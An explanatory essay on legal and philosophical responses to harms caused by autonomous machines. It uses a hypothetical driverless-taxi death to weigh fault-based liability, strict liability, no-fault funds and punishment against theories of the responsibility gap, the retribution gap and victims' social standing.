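# Blame and the worth of victims when machines cause harm

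## What blame, punishment and compensation each do after a harm

To blame someone is to judge them at fault for a wrong and to respond with, for example, anger, reproach or a demand for an explanation. Punishment is a burden that an authority, usually the state, deliberately imposes on someone for an offence. Compensation is money or other help for the injured person or their family. The same person often faces blame and punishment and has to pay compensation. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the legal scholar John Danaher gives the example of a drunk driver who hits a pedestrian. The driver caused the injury, deserves blame for it, pays compensation and goes to prison. When a machine acting without a human operator injures someone, an insurer or a public fund can pay compensation even if nobody deserves blame. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether the victim then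 loses something that money does not replace.

### A death without a driver

Suppose a woman called Joan Pell is carrying a large wall mirror home across a side street as a driverless taxi approaches. Its software mistakes the reflection for empty road, and the car keeps its speed and kills her. No passenger or remote operator could have stopped it. The company that built and runs the taxi had tested it over millions of kilometres, but never with a mirror. Nobody had written a rule about mirrors, because the software learned to recognise objects from recordings of ordinary driving.

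A prosecutor could charge the company or one of its managers, and would have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A serious charge would typically require proof that the defendant intended harm or was reckless or grossly negligent, so a company that tested its cars with care would probably not be convicted. If the court did convict, a manager might go to prison, or the company would pay a fine to the state, none of which would go to Joan's family. The verdict would still be a public finding that a named defendant committed a crime in causing her death.

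Joan's family could instead sue under tort law, the part of private law that lets an injured person, or the family of someone who has died, sue whoever wronged them, usually for money. The usual claim would be negligence, a form of fault-based liability, meaning that the company has to pay only if the family shows that it acted carelessly or intentionally. The family needs to show only that this is more likely than not. If it wins, the company pays the family, and the court declares that the company's carelessness killed Joan.

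That declaration is weaker and rarer than it sounds. Courts measure carelessness against what a reasonable person would have done, and a defendant can fall short of that standard without deserving moral blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* describes the leading case, in which a farmer tried to stop his hayrick from catching fire, made matters worse and burned down his neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but still held him liable. The same entry notes that parties settle the vast majority of tort cases before trial, so most families who sue never get a court's finding. Joan's family might also lose. Danaher, drawing on the law professor Ryan Calo, points out that many negligence tests depend on whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury, and a machine that learns may do things its maker could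 not foresee.

Strict liability removes that obstacle by requiring a named defendant to pay for harm even if it took all reasonable care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) contrasts blasting with driving. Someone who uses dynamite has a duty not to injure people "full stop", whereas a driver has a duty not to injure them negligently. If legislators put driverless taxis in the same class as dynamite, Joan's family would have to prove that the taxi killed her, and the company's record of careful testing would be no defence. The company would have to pay, and the judgment would name it. It is less clear what the public would learn about the death. Some people would see the judgment as a cost of doing business, but on the encyclopedia's account, a blaster who injures someone has failed in a duty, however careful he was.

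Under a no-fault scheme, a fund or insurance system pays injured people without deciding whether anyone wronged them. Such schemes often replace the right to sue. Many places have them for workplace injuries or car accidents, and New Zealand has one for personal injury in general. Joan's family would send in a claim, an official would check that her death was covered, and the fund would pay. The money might come from taxpayers or from a levy on every operator of driverless vehicles. Nobody would ask whether this company had been careless, and the decision need not mention the company. The public record would show that a woman died in an accident and that her family had a right to support. Legislators can also combine these responses, for instance by setting up a fund and still allowing prosecutors to pursue reckless companies.

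### Harm, wrong and the aims of a response

Much of the disagreement over these options depends on the difference between a harm and a wrong. A harm is a setback to someone's interests, such as an injury, a loss or a death. A wrong is a failure to treat someone as they have a right to be treated. Either can occur without the other. In the older Stanford entry's example, a player who loses at tennis may be hurt, but the winner had no duty to lose. Conversely, someone who walks across a stranger's land without permission wrongs the owner even if they leave no mark. Joan's death is certainly a harm. Whether it is also a wrong depends on what the company owed her and whether it fell short, and a no-fault fund doesn't decide that.

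The four legal responses also serve different aims. Compensation makes up for a loss, as far as money can. It can do this no matter who caused the loss, and a lawsuit is an expensive way to provide it.

Deterrence gives people a reason to avoid causing future harm. Fault-based and strict liability have similar deterrent effects. Suppose that a taxi company can spend $90 on a precaution that prevents an expected loss of $100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the economics of tort explains that a rational company will take the precaution under either rule. If the precaution costs $110, the company will decline it under either rule, but will have to pay for the injury only under strict liability. For punishment, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* reports that the certainty of getting caught seems to deter more than the severity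 of the sentence. A no-fault fund gives a company an incentive to avoid harm only if its levies rise with the company's accident record.

Retribution is punishment given because the wrongdoer deserves it, not to prevent future harm. It must be proportionate to guilt, so it has no proper target when nobody is guilty.

The remaining aim is expressive. The expressive function of a response is the message it conveys to the people involved and to the public, apart from its material effects. The clearest example is nominal damages, token sums that a court awards to recognise that a wrong took place. One dollar is too little to compensate the plaintiff or deter anyone, but the award gives her an official statement that the defendant wronged her. Some philosophers, among them Jean Hampton and Scott Hershovitz, think that victims need such a statement because a wrong puts their social standing in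 doubt. Social standing is the extent to which other people treat a person as someone who counts and may not be wronged. Vindication means restoring or affirming that standing by publicly treating what happened as a wrong.

### Feinberg on condemnation

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the idea that punishment carries a message its modern form in his 1965 article "The Expressive Function of Punishment". Philosophers of the time defined punishment as hard treatment that a legal authority imposes on someone for breaking a legal rule. Feinberg thought this definition left out condemnation, as Primoratz (1989) explains in *Punishment as Language*. A parking ticket fits the definition, but it is only a penalty because it doesn't condemn the driver. Feinberg called punishment "a conventional device for the expression of attitudes of resentment and indignation" (quoted in Hanna, 2007,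 *Say What?*). On this view, a prison sentence consists of the loss of liberty and the condemnation that this loss conveys.

According to *The Expressive Theory*, Pomona College's course notes on the article, Feinberg used his distinction to explain why people tolerate strict liability when the sanction is a fine but not when it is imprisonment. If prison condemns, then imprisoning someone who took every care condemns a person who does not deserve it. A strict rule could therefore require the taxi company to pay money for Joan's death, but it would not justify imprisoning the company's chief engineer.

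Primoratz lists four things that Feinberg thought punishment could do only because it condemns. In Joan's case, a conviction would let the state disown the company's conduct and show that the community refuses to tolerate it. It would also uphold the law that the company broke. By placing the blame on the company, it would clear anyone else under suspicion, which might include Joan, since some people would say she should have watched the road. In Feinberg's list, punishment vindicates the law and benefits the victim only indirectly. Later writers put the victim at the centre.

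Feinberg was explaining what punishment is, and as Primoratz points out, this does not show that anyone ought to punish. Feinberg compared hard treatment to wearing black at funerals, a symbol that a society happens to have adopted. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon inferred that if the purpose is to express something, we could just as well "say it with flowers". Anthony Skillen objected that losing years of one's liberty suits condemnation by its nature, whereas a colour is a neutral sign. Hanna grants that some signs may suit the message better than others, but argues that punishment is still only one way a society could express criticism.

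The argument matters for no-fault schemes because a fund that pays Joan's family cannot supply condemnation if that requires a punishment or at least a judgment against someone. If convention determines what counts as condemnation, a public inquiry or an official apology might express it alongside the fund's payment. But such a convention would have to exist first, and at present nobody takes a letter from an accident fund as a condemnation of the company whose car was involved.

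### The responsibility gap and the retribution gap

Condemnation also needs someone to condemn. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that with learning machines there would increasingly be no such person. He assumed that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which requires that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose what to do. If an ordinary machine works as the manufacturer specified, the operator is responsible for what it does, and if it does not, the manufacturer is. But a machine that learns while in use changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagined a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting, and a robot dog that learns that galloping saves battery power and then runs into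 a small child. Nobody chose these actions or could have predicted them. Nor do they prove that the engineers were incompetent, because a system that learns by trial and error is bound to make errors. A responsibility gap is a case of this kind, in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held morally responsible for it.

The argument applies less well to Joan's death than to the lift. A company can train its driving software, stop the learning and test the result before any car goes out. It may not be able to predict every mistake, but it decides when the software is good enough to release. Matthias leaves some room for this reply by conceding that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly warning of their dangers.

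Robert Sparrow extended the worry to weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). Danaher summarises Sparrow as arguing that the principles of just war require a morally responsible agent behind lethal decisions, and that highly autonomous weapons undermine this requirement. Sparrow called for a ban on such weapons, partly for this reason.

Danaher thought that this debate had neglected a distinction. If the worry is that victims will go unpaid, strict liability or a social insurance fund can deal with it. It is much harder to find someone who deserves punishment. His argument has six steps:

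1. When an agent causes a morally harmful outcome, people look for someone to blame and punish, either that agent or whoever is responsible for it. Many philosophers think that they are right to do so.
2. As robots spread, they will cause more of these outcomes.
3. People will therefore want to blame and punish robots, or the companies and programmers behind them.
4. Neither the robots nor the people behind them will be appropriate targets.
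5. If people want to punish a culprit and no appropriate one exists, there is a retribution gap.
6. The spread of robots will therefore open up a retribution gap.

Danaher supports the first step with psychological evidence that people readily see agency behind movement and will punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. He also cites the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley, who found that people, including those who say they favour deterrence, tend to punish according to what the offender deserves. Most of this evidence concerns human offenders, and whether people react in the same way to machines is a separate empirical question.

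In the fourth step, Danaher argues that robots probably lack the beliefs and intentions that guilt requires. Their makers are capable of both, but did not intend or recklessly disregard an outcome they could not foresee, and any remaining blame is spread thinly over a large team. Danaher claims this about many cases, not all. There would be no gap, for example, if the taxi company had ignored reports of earlier crashes involving mirrors.

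Danaher accepts that nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it, which a strict believer in retribution might take to mean that there is no gap. His gap is between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves, and he is sceptical about the easy ways of closing it. People could blame the machine itself, as the hotel owner in the BBC comedy *Fawlty Towers* does when he thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. But they would be fooling themselves, and manufacturers might start to design robots that draw blame away from the company. Another option is to make senior managers answer for their robots as military commanders answer for their troops. That rule has a troubling history. The Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita was executed after the Second World War for crimes by troops with whom he had lost contact, and of which he was allegedly unaware. A harsh rule might also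 delay self-driving cars that would save lives.

Danaher predicts three consequences if the gap stays open. The public, or companies with something to hide, may find scapegoats. People may lose trust in a legal system that punishes nobody for deaths they regard as crimes, and some may take the law into their own hands. And those who oppose retribution altogether may find it easier to argue for a criminal justice system that concentrates on reducing harm. These predictions concern the people who want to punish, the people they might punish unfairly and the legal system, but not Joan Pell. Danaher's argument does not establish that an unfilled gap would also lower the victim's standing.

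Philosophers also disagree about whether the gaps are real. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) surveys the dispute. Peter Königs calls the gaps a "philosophical mirage", arguing that when AI does harm, a developer or user has been reckless or malicious. Johannes Himmelreich likewise argues that most cases, properly described, involve someone with enough control to be responsible. Daniel Tigard thinks that some apparent gaps close once we consider answerability, which means owing the victim an explanation whether or not one is to blame. The taxi company could owe Joan's family an account of what its software did even if no engineer had been careless.

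If responsibility gaps do exist, it is uncertain whether law can fill them. Christian List proposes that when an AI system cannot itself bear responsibility, someone should accept strict liability for the harm it does, as a second-best solution. Da Silva replies that treating people as responsible does not make them so, and that no-fault schemes do not make anyone responsible either. On this view, Joan's family would be compensated but the moral gap would remain. In later work from 2022, Danaher argues that some gaps are worth having, because machines can take over tragic choices that would otherwise weigh on people. For Joan's family, a no-fault fund may hide a real wrong if Königs is right. But if Matthias is right, there may be no wrongdoer for a court to find, and a trial would only put the family through a long search.

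### What it would mean to value victims less

The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry asks whether "anything of moral significance" is lost when other schemes replace negligence suits. One possible answer is that these schemes erode "public valuation of victims", which can mean at least three things.

It can mean that people think less of the individual victim. Joan's neighbours might come to see her death as bad luck, or as her own silly fault, because no one in authority told them otherwise.

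It can also refer to the victim's group. If a fund pays a standard rate for pedestrian deaths every year and no company ever has to answer for one, people may start to think of pedestrians as a routine expense. The same could happen to residents of the districts with the most driverless taxis. This might happen even if everyone who knew Joan continued to honour her memory.

Public demand for prevention might instead weaken while regard for victims holds steady. People could feel sorry for Joan and her family, see that the fund had paid, and lose interest in whether the company ever trained its cars to recognise a mirror. A survey of attitudes towards victims would miss this effect, which would show up as lower support for regulation and eventually as more deaths.

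In each case the answer depends on what the no-fault scheme replaces. Under fault-based law, most suits settle and some families lose, so the scheme should not be compared with a system that gives every bereaved family a public verdict. It should be judged by whether victims of machines would count for less, in any of these senses, than they do under fault-based law in practice.

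## The view that victims need the wrong to be named

Some philosophers argue that victims would count for less under a scheme that pays them without determining who was at fault. In their view, someone who wrongs another person treats that person as if they did not matter. If nobody responds, other people, and perhaps the victim too, may conclude that such treatment is acceptable. A public response that treats the act as a wrong rejects this conclusion and so protects the victim's social standing. They argue that a payment, however large, cannot do this if it leaves open whether anyone did wrong.

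The argument was originally about crimes and deliberate insults, where its first step is easiest to accept. Hershovitz (2017), in *Treating Wrongs as Wrongs*, extended it to carelessness. The argument is harder to apply to Joan Pell's death under the driverless taxi, because it isn't obvious that anyone treated her as if she did not matter.

### Wrongs as messages

The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy, whom Hershovitz quotes, thought that people resent moral injuries both because they hurt and because they are "symbolic communications". A wrongdoer tells the victim through his act that "I count but you do not", or "I am here up high and you are there down below". Murphy added that most people's self-respect depends partly on how much others think they matter, which leaves them vulnerable to such messages.

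The wrongdoer need not intend the message. A pickpocket only wants the money, but the theft shows how little the owner's rights matter to him. Kauppinen (2014), in *Hate and Punishment*, says that people "enact" an attitude when attributing it to them makes the best sense of what they do. He describes a friend who played the guitar for a group of admiring young women at a wedding. The friend's wife accused him of flirting, and he protested that he had no interest in them. Kauppinen thinks she had a point, because his behaviour reasonably expressed an interest whatever he felt. If this is right, a company can express disregard for pedestrians even if nobody who works there feels any.

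The second step comes from Hieronymi's *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness* (2001), which tries to explain how a victim can forgive without pretending that the wrong was minor. On her account, a victim who resents a wrong judges that the act was serious, that the wrongdoer is a person from whom we can expect better, and that she ought not to be wronged. Other things being equal, it follows that the past act is still a threat. A past wrong that has met with no apology, punishment, restitution or other recognition "makes a claim" that people may treat the victim this way, and her resentment protests against that claim. Hieronymi admits that this picture is metaphorical. The threat she has in mind is that people will come to think the wrongdoer did nothing unacceptable, not that he will strike again.

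A sincere apology can remove the threat because the person who made the claim withdraws it. But the wrongdoer does not control what his act means to everyone else. Hieronymi notes that if the community still sees the victim as diminished, the victim might reasonably want a public acknowledgement before she forgives, though nothing in this account requires it to come from a court. With strong support from the community, she might be able to forgive someone who never repents.

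A harm expresses a claim about the victim only if someone is behind it. "We don't resent accidents, because they make no such claim," Hieronymi writes, and someone who resents a natural injury is treating nature as if it had a moral point of view. She adds that people rarely resent harm done by children, because a child's opinion of the victim carries too little weight.

### Hampton on moral injury

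Jean Hampton came to this view after giving up a different theory of punishment. Dagger (2011), in *Jean Hampton's Theory of Punishment*, recounts that in 1984 she justified punishment as a way to morally educate offenders. She later accepted that many criminals, such as revolutionary zealots, would not learn the lesson, and that the theory neglected their victims.

Hampton's new theory starts from Kant's idea that all human beings have equal worth. Nobody can take that worth away, so a wrongdoer can only make his victim appear to be worth less, which Hampton called diminishment. *Moral Injury and the Puzzle of Immunity-Violation* (Gero, 2010) explains the idea through Hampton's comparison with the Book of Kells, a medieval illuminated manuscript. Because the book is valuable, only some ways of treating it are appropriate, and anyone who deliberately burned it would be denying its value.

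Hampton's human example is a white farmer who hung a black farmhand and his four sons from a tree in sacks, mutilated one of them and burned them all. The victims suffered what she called moral injury, in two forms. The farmer destroyed things to which their worth entitled them, including their lives. He also damaged the acknowledgement of that worth by encouraging onlookers, and even the victims themselves, to believe that such men had no claim to be treated as persons. Gero points out that the second form needs hardly any physical harm. The farmer could have caused it by spitting on the men in front of their neighbours.

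Punishment is meant to repair this injury. Hampton described retributive punishment as "the defeat of the wrongdoer at the hands of the victim", with the state usually acting for the victim, and said that it "symbolizes the correct relative value" of the two. Since they are equal in human worth, the punishment must be proportionate. A trivial penalty for a grave assault would leave the offender above his victim and so confirm part of what his act implied. An excessive one would place him below her. The right amount therefore depends on how far he diminished her, not on what would deter the next offender.

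Dagger observes that this theory fits some crimes badly, since it is hard to see tax evasion, shoplifting or speeding as an attempt to degrade anyone. Hampton replied that a tax evader acts as if he were worth more than the law-abiding people whose cooperation he exploits. Dagger accepts the reply, but it leaves the idea of a demeaning message with much less content. A tax evader has no particular victim in mind, and his neighbours probably do not think less of themselves or of each other because of him.

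According to Gero, Hampton first thought that only punishment could reassert a victim's value, but later accepted that some other responses could too. Her later view is therefore easier to reconcile with a no-fault scheme, provided that something besides the payment recognises the wrong.

### From punishment to damages

Hershovitz thinks that a tort judgment can vindicate a victim much as punishment does. His leading example is *Alcorn v. Mitchell*, an 1872 Illinois case. Alcorn, a wealthy man, had sued Mitchell for taking down his fence, and lost. Just after the court adjourned, Alcorn spat a mixture of saliva, whiskey and drugs into Mitchell's face. The onlookers demanded that Mitchell kill him on the spot. Mitchell sued for battery instead, and a jury awarded him $2,000, which the trial court cut to $1,000. Relative to GDP per head, $1,000 then was equivalent to about $255,000 in 2012.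 Mitchell had no medical bills or lost wages, and the damages were openly "vindictive". The Illinois Supreme Court upheld them because they spared people the "necessity of resort to personal violence".

Hershovitz argues that neither revenge nor damages could have undone Mitchell's experience, but either would have shown that Alcorn had wronged him and how seriously. Hershovitz does not want to bring back the culture of honour behind the crowd's demand, in which a man could gain standing only if another lost it. He thinks that tort law now protects dignity, which everyone can have equally. Mitchell kept his dignity in the moral sense even with the spit on his face, but he could have lost it in another sense if other people had stopped respecting it, and they could prevent that. "We are the agents of morality," Hershovitz writes, meaning that a right protects people only if others act on it.

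Hershovitz thinks the jury had to do more than say that Alcorn was wrong, because actions often express an attitude better than words. No insult would have conveyed as much contempt for Mitchell as what Alcorn did. Similarly, a parent who says that she loves her child but will make no sacrifice for him undermines her own claim.

A Wisconsin case from the 1990s supports Hershovitz. Steenberg Homes wanted to deliver a mobile home across land owned by a couple named Jacque. The couple refused several times, but the firm did it anyway. The sheriff issued a citation that explicitly named the wrong as trespass, but set the penalty at $30 when it could have been up to $1,000. The Jacques were not satisfied and sued. The jury awarded them one dollar in nominal damages and $100,000 in punitive damages. On Hershovitz's reading, the sheriff's small fine implied that the wrong was a small one. The Wisconsin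 Supreme Court added that the firm had to lose more than it had gained by trespassing, because otherwise it could have treated the couple's right as something with a price.

An accident fund can also pay large sums, but it pays the same for an injury no matter who caused it, so the amount doesn't reflect what the community thinks of the injurer's conduct.

Hershovitz's view differs from Hampton's in a way that matters for machines. He thinks that a criminal conviction condemns the offender and lowers his standing, whereas a tort judgment usually vindicates the victim without condemning anybody. A defendant may have an excellent excuse, and so deserve no blame, but he needs an excuse only because he has breached a right. Danaher's retribution gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody deserves punishment, would therefore not rule out vindication. Joan's family would need someone who breached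 her rights, but not someone who deserved to suffer for it. (On the same ground, Hershovitz counts strict liability as a finding of wrong.)

### The accident at Sears

Most tort cases concern accidents, and Hershovitz's main example of one is *Kresin v. Sears*. Rosa Kresin, who was 73 and in good health, was leaving a Sears Auto Center in Illinois when an employee, Alfredo Jijon, backed a van out of the service bay next to the door. He later admitted he had not checked the rear-view mirror. The van crushed her and left her blind, incontinent and unable to walk unaided. A jury awarded her just over $16.5 million, including $15 million for pain and suffering, disability and disfigurement.

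Hershovitz accepts that none of Murphy's messages fits Jijon, who had no wish to put Kresin in her place. He finds a related message in Jijon's careless driving: "I don't have to watch out for you." The jury rejected that message by finding Jijon negligent. Hieronymi had observed that lasting damage "testifies to the deed", and money could not restore Kresin's sight. But the award of damages changed what her injuries signified by making them Jijon's responsibility. Without it, they would have been daily evidence of mistreatment that her community did not care to do anything about.

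The appeal offers some support for this reading. Sears argued that $15 million was excessive for a woman of Kresin's age, and that it would be a record for an Illinois plaintiff over 70. This was a reasonable point if damages exist to make up for a loss, because an older person has fewer years of suffering ahead. Her lawyers replied that Sears wanted the court to declare it acceptable to destroy a life if the person was 70 or older. The judges did not reduce the award. They may have thought the sum was fair, but her lawyers clearly expected them to care what a reduction would imply about old people.

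### Insurance and confidential settlement

As far as Hershovitz could discover, Jijon paid nothing. Sears paid, and it would have paid less if its landlord's insurance policy had not excluded car accidents. In most cases an insurer pays. Hershovitz thinks the judgment still sends its message, because it names the defendant whoever provides the money. A convict, by contrast, cannot send someone else to prison in his place, because his confinement is itself part of the condemnation. Hershovitz adds that insurance can be a way of taking responsibility, since a responsible person knows that he may injure someone and arranges in advance to be able to pay. This is a good defence of insurance that pays after a court has found a wrong, but it does not support schemes that pay without any inquiry into whether there was one.

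Settlement is a more serious problem, because the parties usually settle before a court decides anything. Hershovitz describes the case of Toya Brown, a shopper whom a security guard at a Burlington Coat Factory store accused of theft in 2005. She showed that she had stolen nothing, but he detained her, spat on her and abused her with racial slurs. She settled for $29,000. Hershovitz says that Brown knew she had made the guard and the store pay for what they did, and that the guard and the store, who were among the most important audiences, knew it too. She could get a settlement only because a court would have heard her case. Still, he regrets that she received less than a full public vindication.

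Benjamin Zipursky, a law professor, reviewed the article for the online journal Jotwell in 2018. He thought it one of the most important works on torts in many years but did not accept this answer. If a confidential settlement counts as expression, almost nobody receives the message, and if only verdicts count, the theory explains a tiny part of tort law. The point of settling is to avoid a decision on whether the defendant wronged the plaintiff, and the defendant admits nothing, unlike a criminal who pleads guilty.

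Zipursky thinks tort law respects victims by giving them power. Anyone who has been wronged can demand redress from the person responsible, and in principle the wealth and connections of either side make no difference. On this view, a confidential settlement is an ordinary use of that power. Suppose a no-fault fund paid Joan's family and also published a finding that the taxi company had wronged her. Hershovitz might be content with that, but on Zipursky's view the family would still have lost something if they could no longer call the company to account themselves.

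Hershovitz says that many victims settle because litigation is slow and they need the money, and that there might be fewer settlements if they had help while their claims were pending. Quick no-fault payments could provide that help. A mixed system that made these payments and let victims sue afterwards might therefore lead to more public findings of wrong than fault-based law now produces.

### Adler's objection

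The legal scholar Matthew Adler published a critique of expressive theories of law in 2000. According to Kauppinen, Adler took Hampton to mean that a wrong leads the community to believe the victim has less moral worth, and that punishment is necessary to reverse this belief. Adler replied that punishment may not be the only or best way to change a community's beliefs. A campaign or a public ceremony might work better.

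*Alcorn* lends some weight to this objection. The people in the courtroom sided with Mitchell at once, before any jury had heard the case, so they did not need a verdict to know that he counted. Hershovitz grants that many people must have known that the spitting was wrong, but he answers that a community will not be believed if it says so and does nothing.

Kauppinen instead replies that Adler looks for the damage in the wrong place. Everyone is morally inviolable, meaning that there are things others may not do to them, and no criminal can change that. But people can also be inviolable in fact, a status that consists in others facing a sanction for violating them. If the law let anyone assault the members of some group with impunity, those people would have a lower status even if nobody ever attacked them. On this account, the sanction is part of the status itself, so a campaign to improve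 opinions could not replace it.

Kauppinen calls this a logical matter, not a psychological one. It follows from his definition of status, which limits what it shows. Someone who uses "social standing" to mean how other people regard a victim can accept his whole argument and still ask whether that regard falls when nobody is punished. Only evidence can settle that question, and the legal scholar Kenworthey Bilz has run experiments on it. Kauppinen's reply is also compatible with some no-fault schemes. A law that shielded companies from every sanction for killing pedestrians would lower pedestrians' status in his sense, but one that ended lawsuits and kept prosecutions for reckless conduct would preserve at least some of the protection.

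### The surgeon's slip and the taxi's mistake

A different objection is that many accidents convey nothing about the victim. The law professor John Goldberg raised it in Jotwell in 2013, in a review of an earlier essay by Hershovitz on Alcorn and revenge. He wrote that inattentive driving and inadvertent medical errors did not seem to carry a degrading message, and suggested that Hershovitz might have a theory of insulting torts rather than of tort law as a whole.

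Hershovitz later conceded much of this. He imagines a surgeon who is attentive to her patient but slips with the scalpel. She is liable because she fell below the standard of her profession, yet nobody would take the slip as an insult, or even as a sign that she did not take the patient seriously. Tort law therefore has a smaller expressive role in such accidents, and he suspects this partly explains why many people think a compensation scheme is adequate for them. But he thinks some role remains, because the way people respond can affect the patient's standing even if the slip did not. If everyone lets the surgeon walk away and leaves the patient to fend for herself, they show that the patient was never really entitled to competent care.

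Zipursky sees an ambiguity in Hershovitz's view. Sometimes Hershovitz means that the defendant's conduct expressed something about the victim, and sometimes that the court does so by imposing liability. Kresin's case involves both, but the surgeon's involves only the second. The same distinction helps with machines, because people may find a message in the machine's error, in the decision to put it on the road, or in the public's response.

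The error itself is the least likely source of an insult to Joan. The taxi's software had no opinion of her worth, and on Hieronymi's account an event without an author makes no claim about anybody. The taxi's mistake is even less of an insult than the surgeon's slip, because the surgeon was at least capable of contempt.

People did decide to deploy the taxi. *Kresin* offers a parallel. The jury put 60 percent of the responsibility on Sears, 35 percent on Jijon and 5 percent on Kresin herself. Hershovitz at first found this odd, since Jijon had reversed without looking. Then he saw a picture of the site. Sears had placed the customers' door right beside a service bay, and it had written a safety manual about backing out but never distributed it. The jury may only have wanted Sears to pay, but it could also have reasoned that the people who laid out the store had failed to watch out for customers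 long before Jijon got into the van.

Kauppinen's account helps show when a taxi company has done something similar. He thinks exposing people to a risk can be a wrong even if no harm results, because it can express an inappropriate attitude towards them. To decide which attitudes a group has, he borrows a test from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. Under this test, a group is committed to whatever it could not credibly disown, given what it openly affirms. For example, a central bank might never say it prefers unemployment to inflation, but a long pattern of decisions could make the preference impossible to deny.

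Suppose engineers had reported taxis misreading mirrors, and managers had put off the repair to avoid delaying the launch. The company could not credibly deny that it had put the launch ahead of pedestrians, and Joan's family would have the same complaint as Kresin. In the original case, however, the company had tested carefully but had not thought of mirrors. An informed observer would probably conclude that it took pedestrians seriously and missed something, much as the surgeon did. The company did expose strangers to some risk for profit, but anyone who drives to work also exposes strangers to risk for their own purposes, and few people see contempt in that.

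To a bystander, the two deaths would look identical. Someone would have to examine the company's records to tell them apart, and a fund that pays regardless of fault has no reason to do so. It would pay both families the same amount, and the family with good reason for resentment might never find out that it had one. This seems a stronger argument against a pure no-fault scheme than any argument about the message the payment sends. But it supports an investigation, and a lawsuit is only one way to get one.

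Hershovitz imagines the public letting the surgeon walk away and leaving the patient to fend for herself. He treats these as one failure, but a no-fault fund would separate them, since the company would still walk away but the family would receive support. Hershovitz would say that this is not enough. If Kresin had received quick payment from a fund, she would have known that her community cared about her well-being, but also that it "did not care enough to recognize in her a right" to ordinary care from others.

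This is persuasive about Kresin, because Jijon did not take ordinary care, but less so about Joan if the company did. If pedestrians have a right only to reasonable care, the careful company respected that right, and the public ignores no wrong if it pays her family and does nothing more. If they have a right not to be killed by driverless cars at all, the company breached it without being to blame, and on Hershovitz's view someone should say that it did. He leaves open which rights a community should recognise, but holds that once it recognises a right, it must treat any breach as a wrong.

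Hershovitz thinks it would be no moral mistake to deal with injuries through social welfare institutions instead of tort law, so long as society found another way to respond to the wrong. He approves of the American no-fault schemes for car accidents, which took minor injuries out of the courts but let people with serious ones sue. By that standard, a fund for AI harms could handle small injuries on its own. If it also barred lawsuits over deaths, it would need another procedure for finding out whether someone had wronged the victim and for saying so in public.

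## The view that liability without fault can still name a wrong

Some writers agree that victims need a public response, but deny that it has to find anyone at fault. On this view, a court can accept that the taxi company was careful and still tell Joan Pell's family that the company wronged her. Hershovitz counts strict liability as a finding of wrong, but defenders of this view have to explain what a company does wrong when it takes every reasonable precaution. If it does nothing wrong, strict liability only moves money, and a fund could do that more cheaply.

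Tilley argues in *Just Strict Liability* that a company wrongs people when it hands the work of looking out for them to a device that cannot care about them, even if the device is efficient and rarely hurts anyone.

### Handing care to a machine

Tilley, a law professor at the University of Iowa, starts from how people act when they get in each other's way. A driver sees a child playing beside the road, realises that the child may run out, and slows down or sounds the horn. Tilley calls these steps sensing, contextualising and acting, and she thinks that care for others depends above all on contextualising. This step draws on knowledge that people gain by living among others, much of which is hard to put into words. Drivers also keep adjusting as the situation changes. If a pedestrian has stopped in the road and points to a shoe stuck in a grate, the driver understands and brakes.

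American tort law already expects this kind of attention. Landowners may not set spring guns against intruders, partly because a person on the spot might realise that an intruder was harmless and spare him. A device removes that chance. Likewise, once dynamite goes off, no one can redirect the blast to spare a passer-by. Tilley calls this a trilateral relationship, because a device stands between two people who would otherwise have dealt with each other directly. The blaster may have good reasons and expect few injuries, but he has decided for his own benefit, without asking anyone, that the people nearby will do without human care. Tilley uses Murphy's phrase to say that this implies he is "up high" while they are "down below".

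Tilley thinks her theory fits the decided cases. Injured people asked courts to class early cars with dynamite and ferocious animals. Judges refused, and a Georgia court said that people should fear the ferocity of the drivers instead. Negligence was the right test because a driver stayed in control. In 1948, the California Supreme Court imposed strict liability for fumigating a building with cyanide gas, which leaks through barriers however carefully the exterminator seals them. Tilley acknowledges that the judges did not speak of delegated care, but the distinction explains both results.

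### Machines that assist and machines that replace

For AI, the test is whether the technology assists a person or replaces one. A person who uses AI as an aid can still take care, so he is liable only if he was careless. If he lets it replace him, he has given up that ability and is strictly liable.

Tilley would apply negligence to some uses of facial recognition and strict liability to others. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after facial recognition software wrongly matched his photograph to a picture of the thief. The officers decided what to do with the match, so Tilley would ask whether they were careless not to compare the two faces themselves. At Knickerbocker Village, a housing complex in New York, similar software controls the doors. It has kept some residents out and let strangers in. If someone were injured as a result, Tilley would hold the complex liable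 whether or not it had been careless.

Engineers rank cars from Level 0, with no automation, to Level 5, for cars that can drive themselves anywhere. Up to Level 2 the system helps a driver who remains in charge, and at Levels 4 and 5 it does the driving. Joan's taxi is at Level 4 or 5, so the company would have to pay, however well it had tested the car. It would be liable because it decided to send out a car with nobody in control who could look out for her.

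Tilley's main example is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a four-lane road. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, the software classed her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unidentified object, but never as a pedestrian, because it could not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It predicted a collision with only 1.5 seconds left, then delayed braking for a second, as Uber had programmed it to do in case of a false alarm. Tilley thinks strict liability would do justice to the victim and signal to other developers that they must allow for jaywalkers.

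The crash is an awkward test of her theory, however, because Uber had put an operator in the car to take over in an emergency. Tilley treats the car as a replacement because Uber considered it Level 4, but another company might claim the protection of the negligence rule by putting an employee in the car with a brake pedal. Morgan, in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*, cites research suggesting that someone who is only watching may be slower than a driver to understand a situation and react. The rule would therefore have to depend on whether the person could really have intervened. Uber's failure to plan for jaywalkers also looks like ordinary carelessness, which a negligence suit could have named. Joan's case is harder because strict liability would have to name a wrong that a negligence suit would miss.

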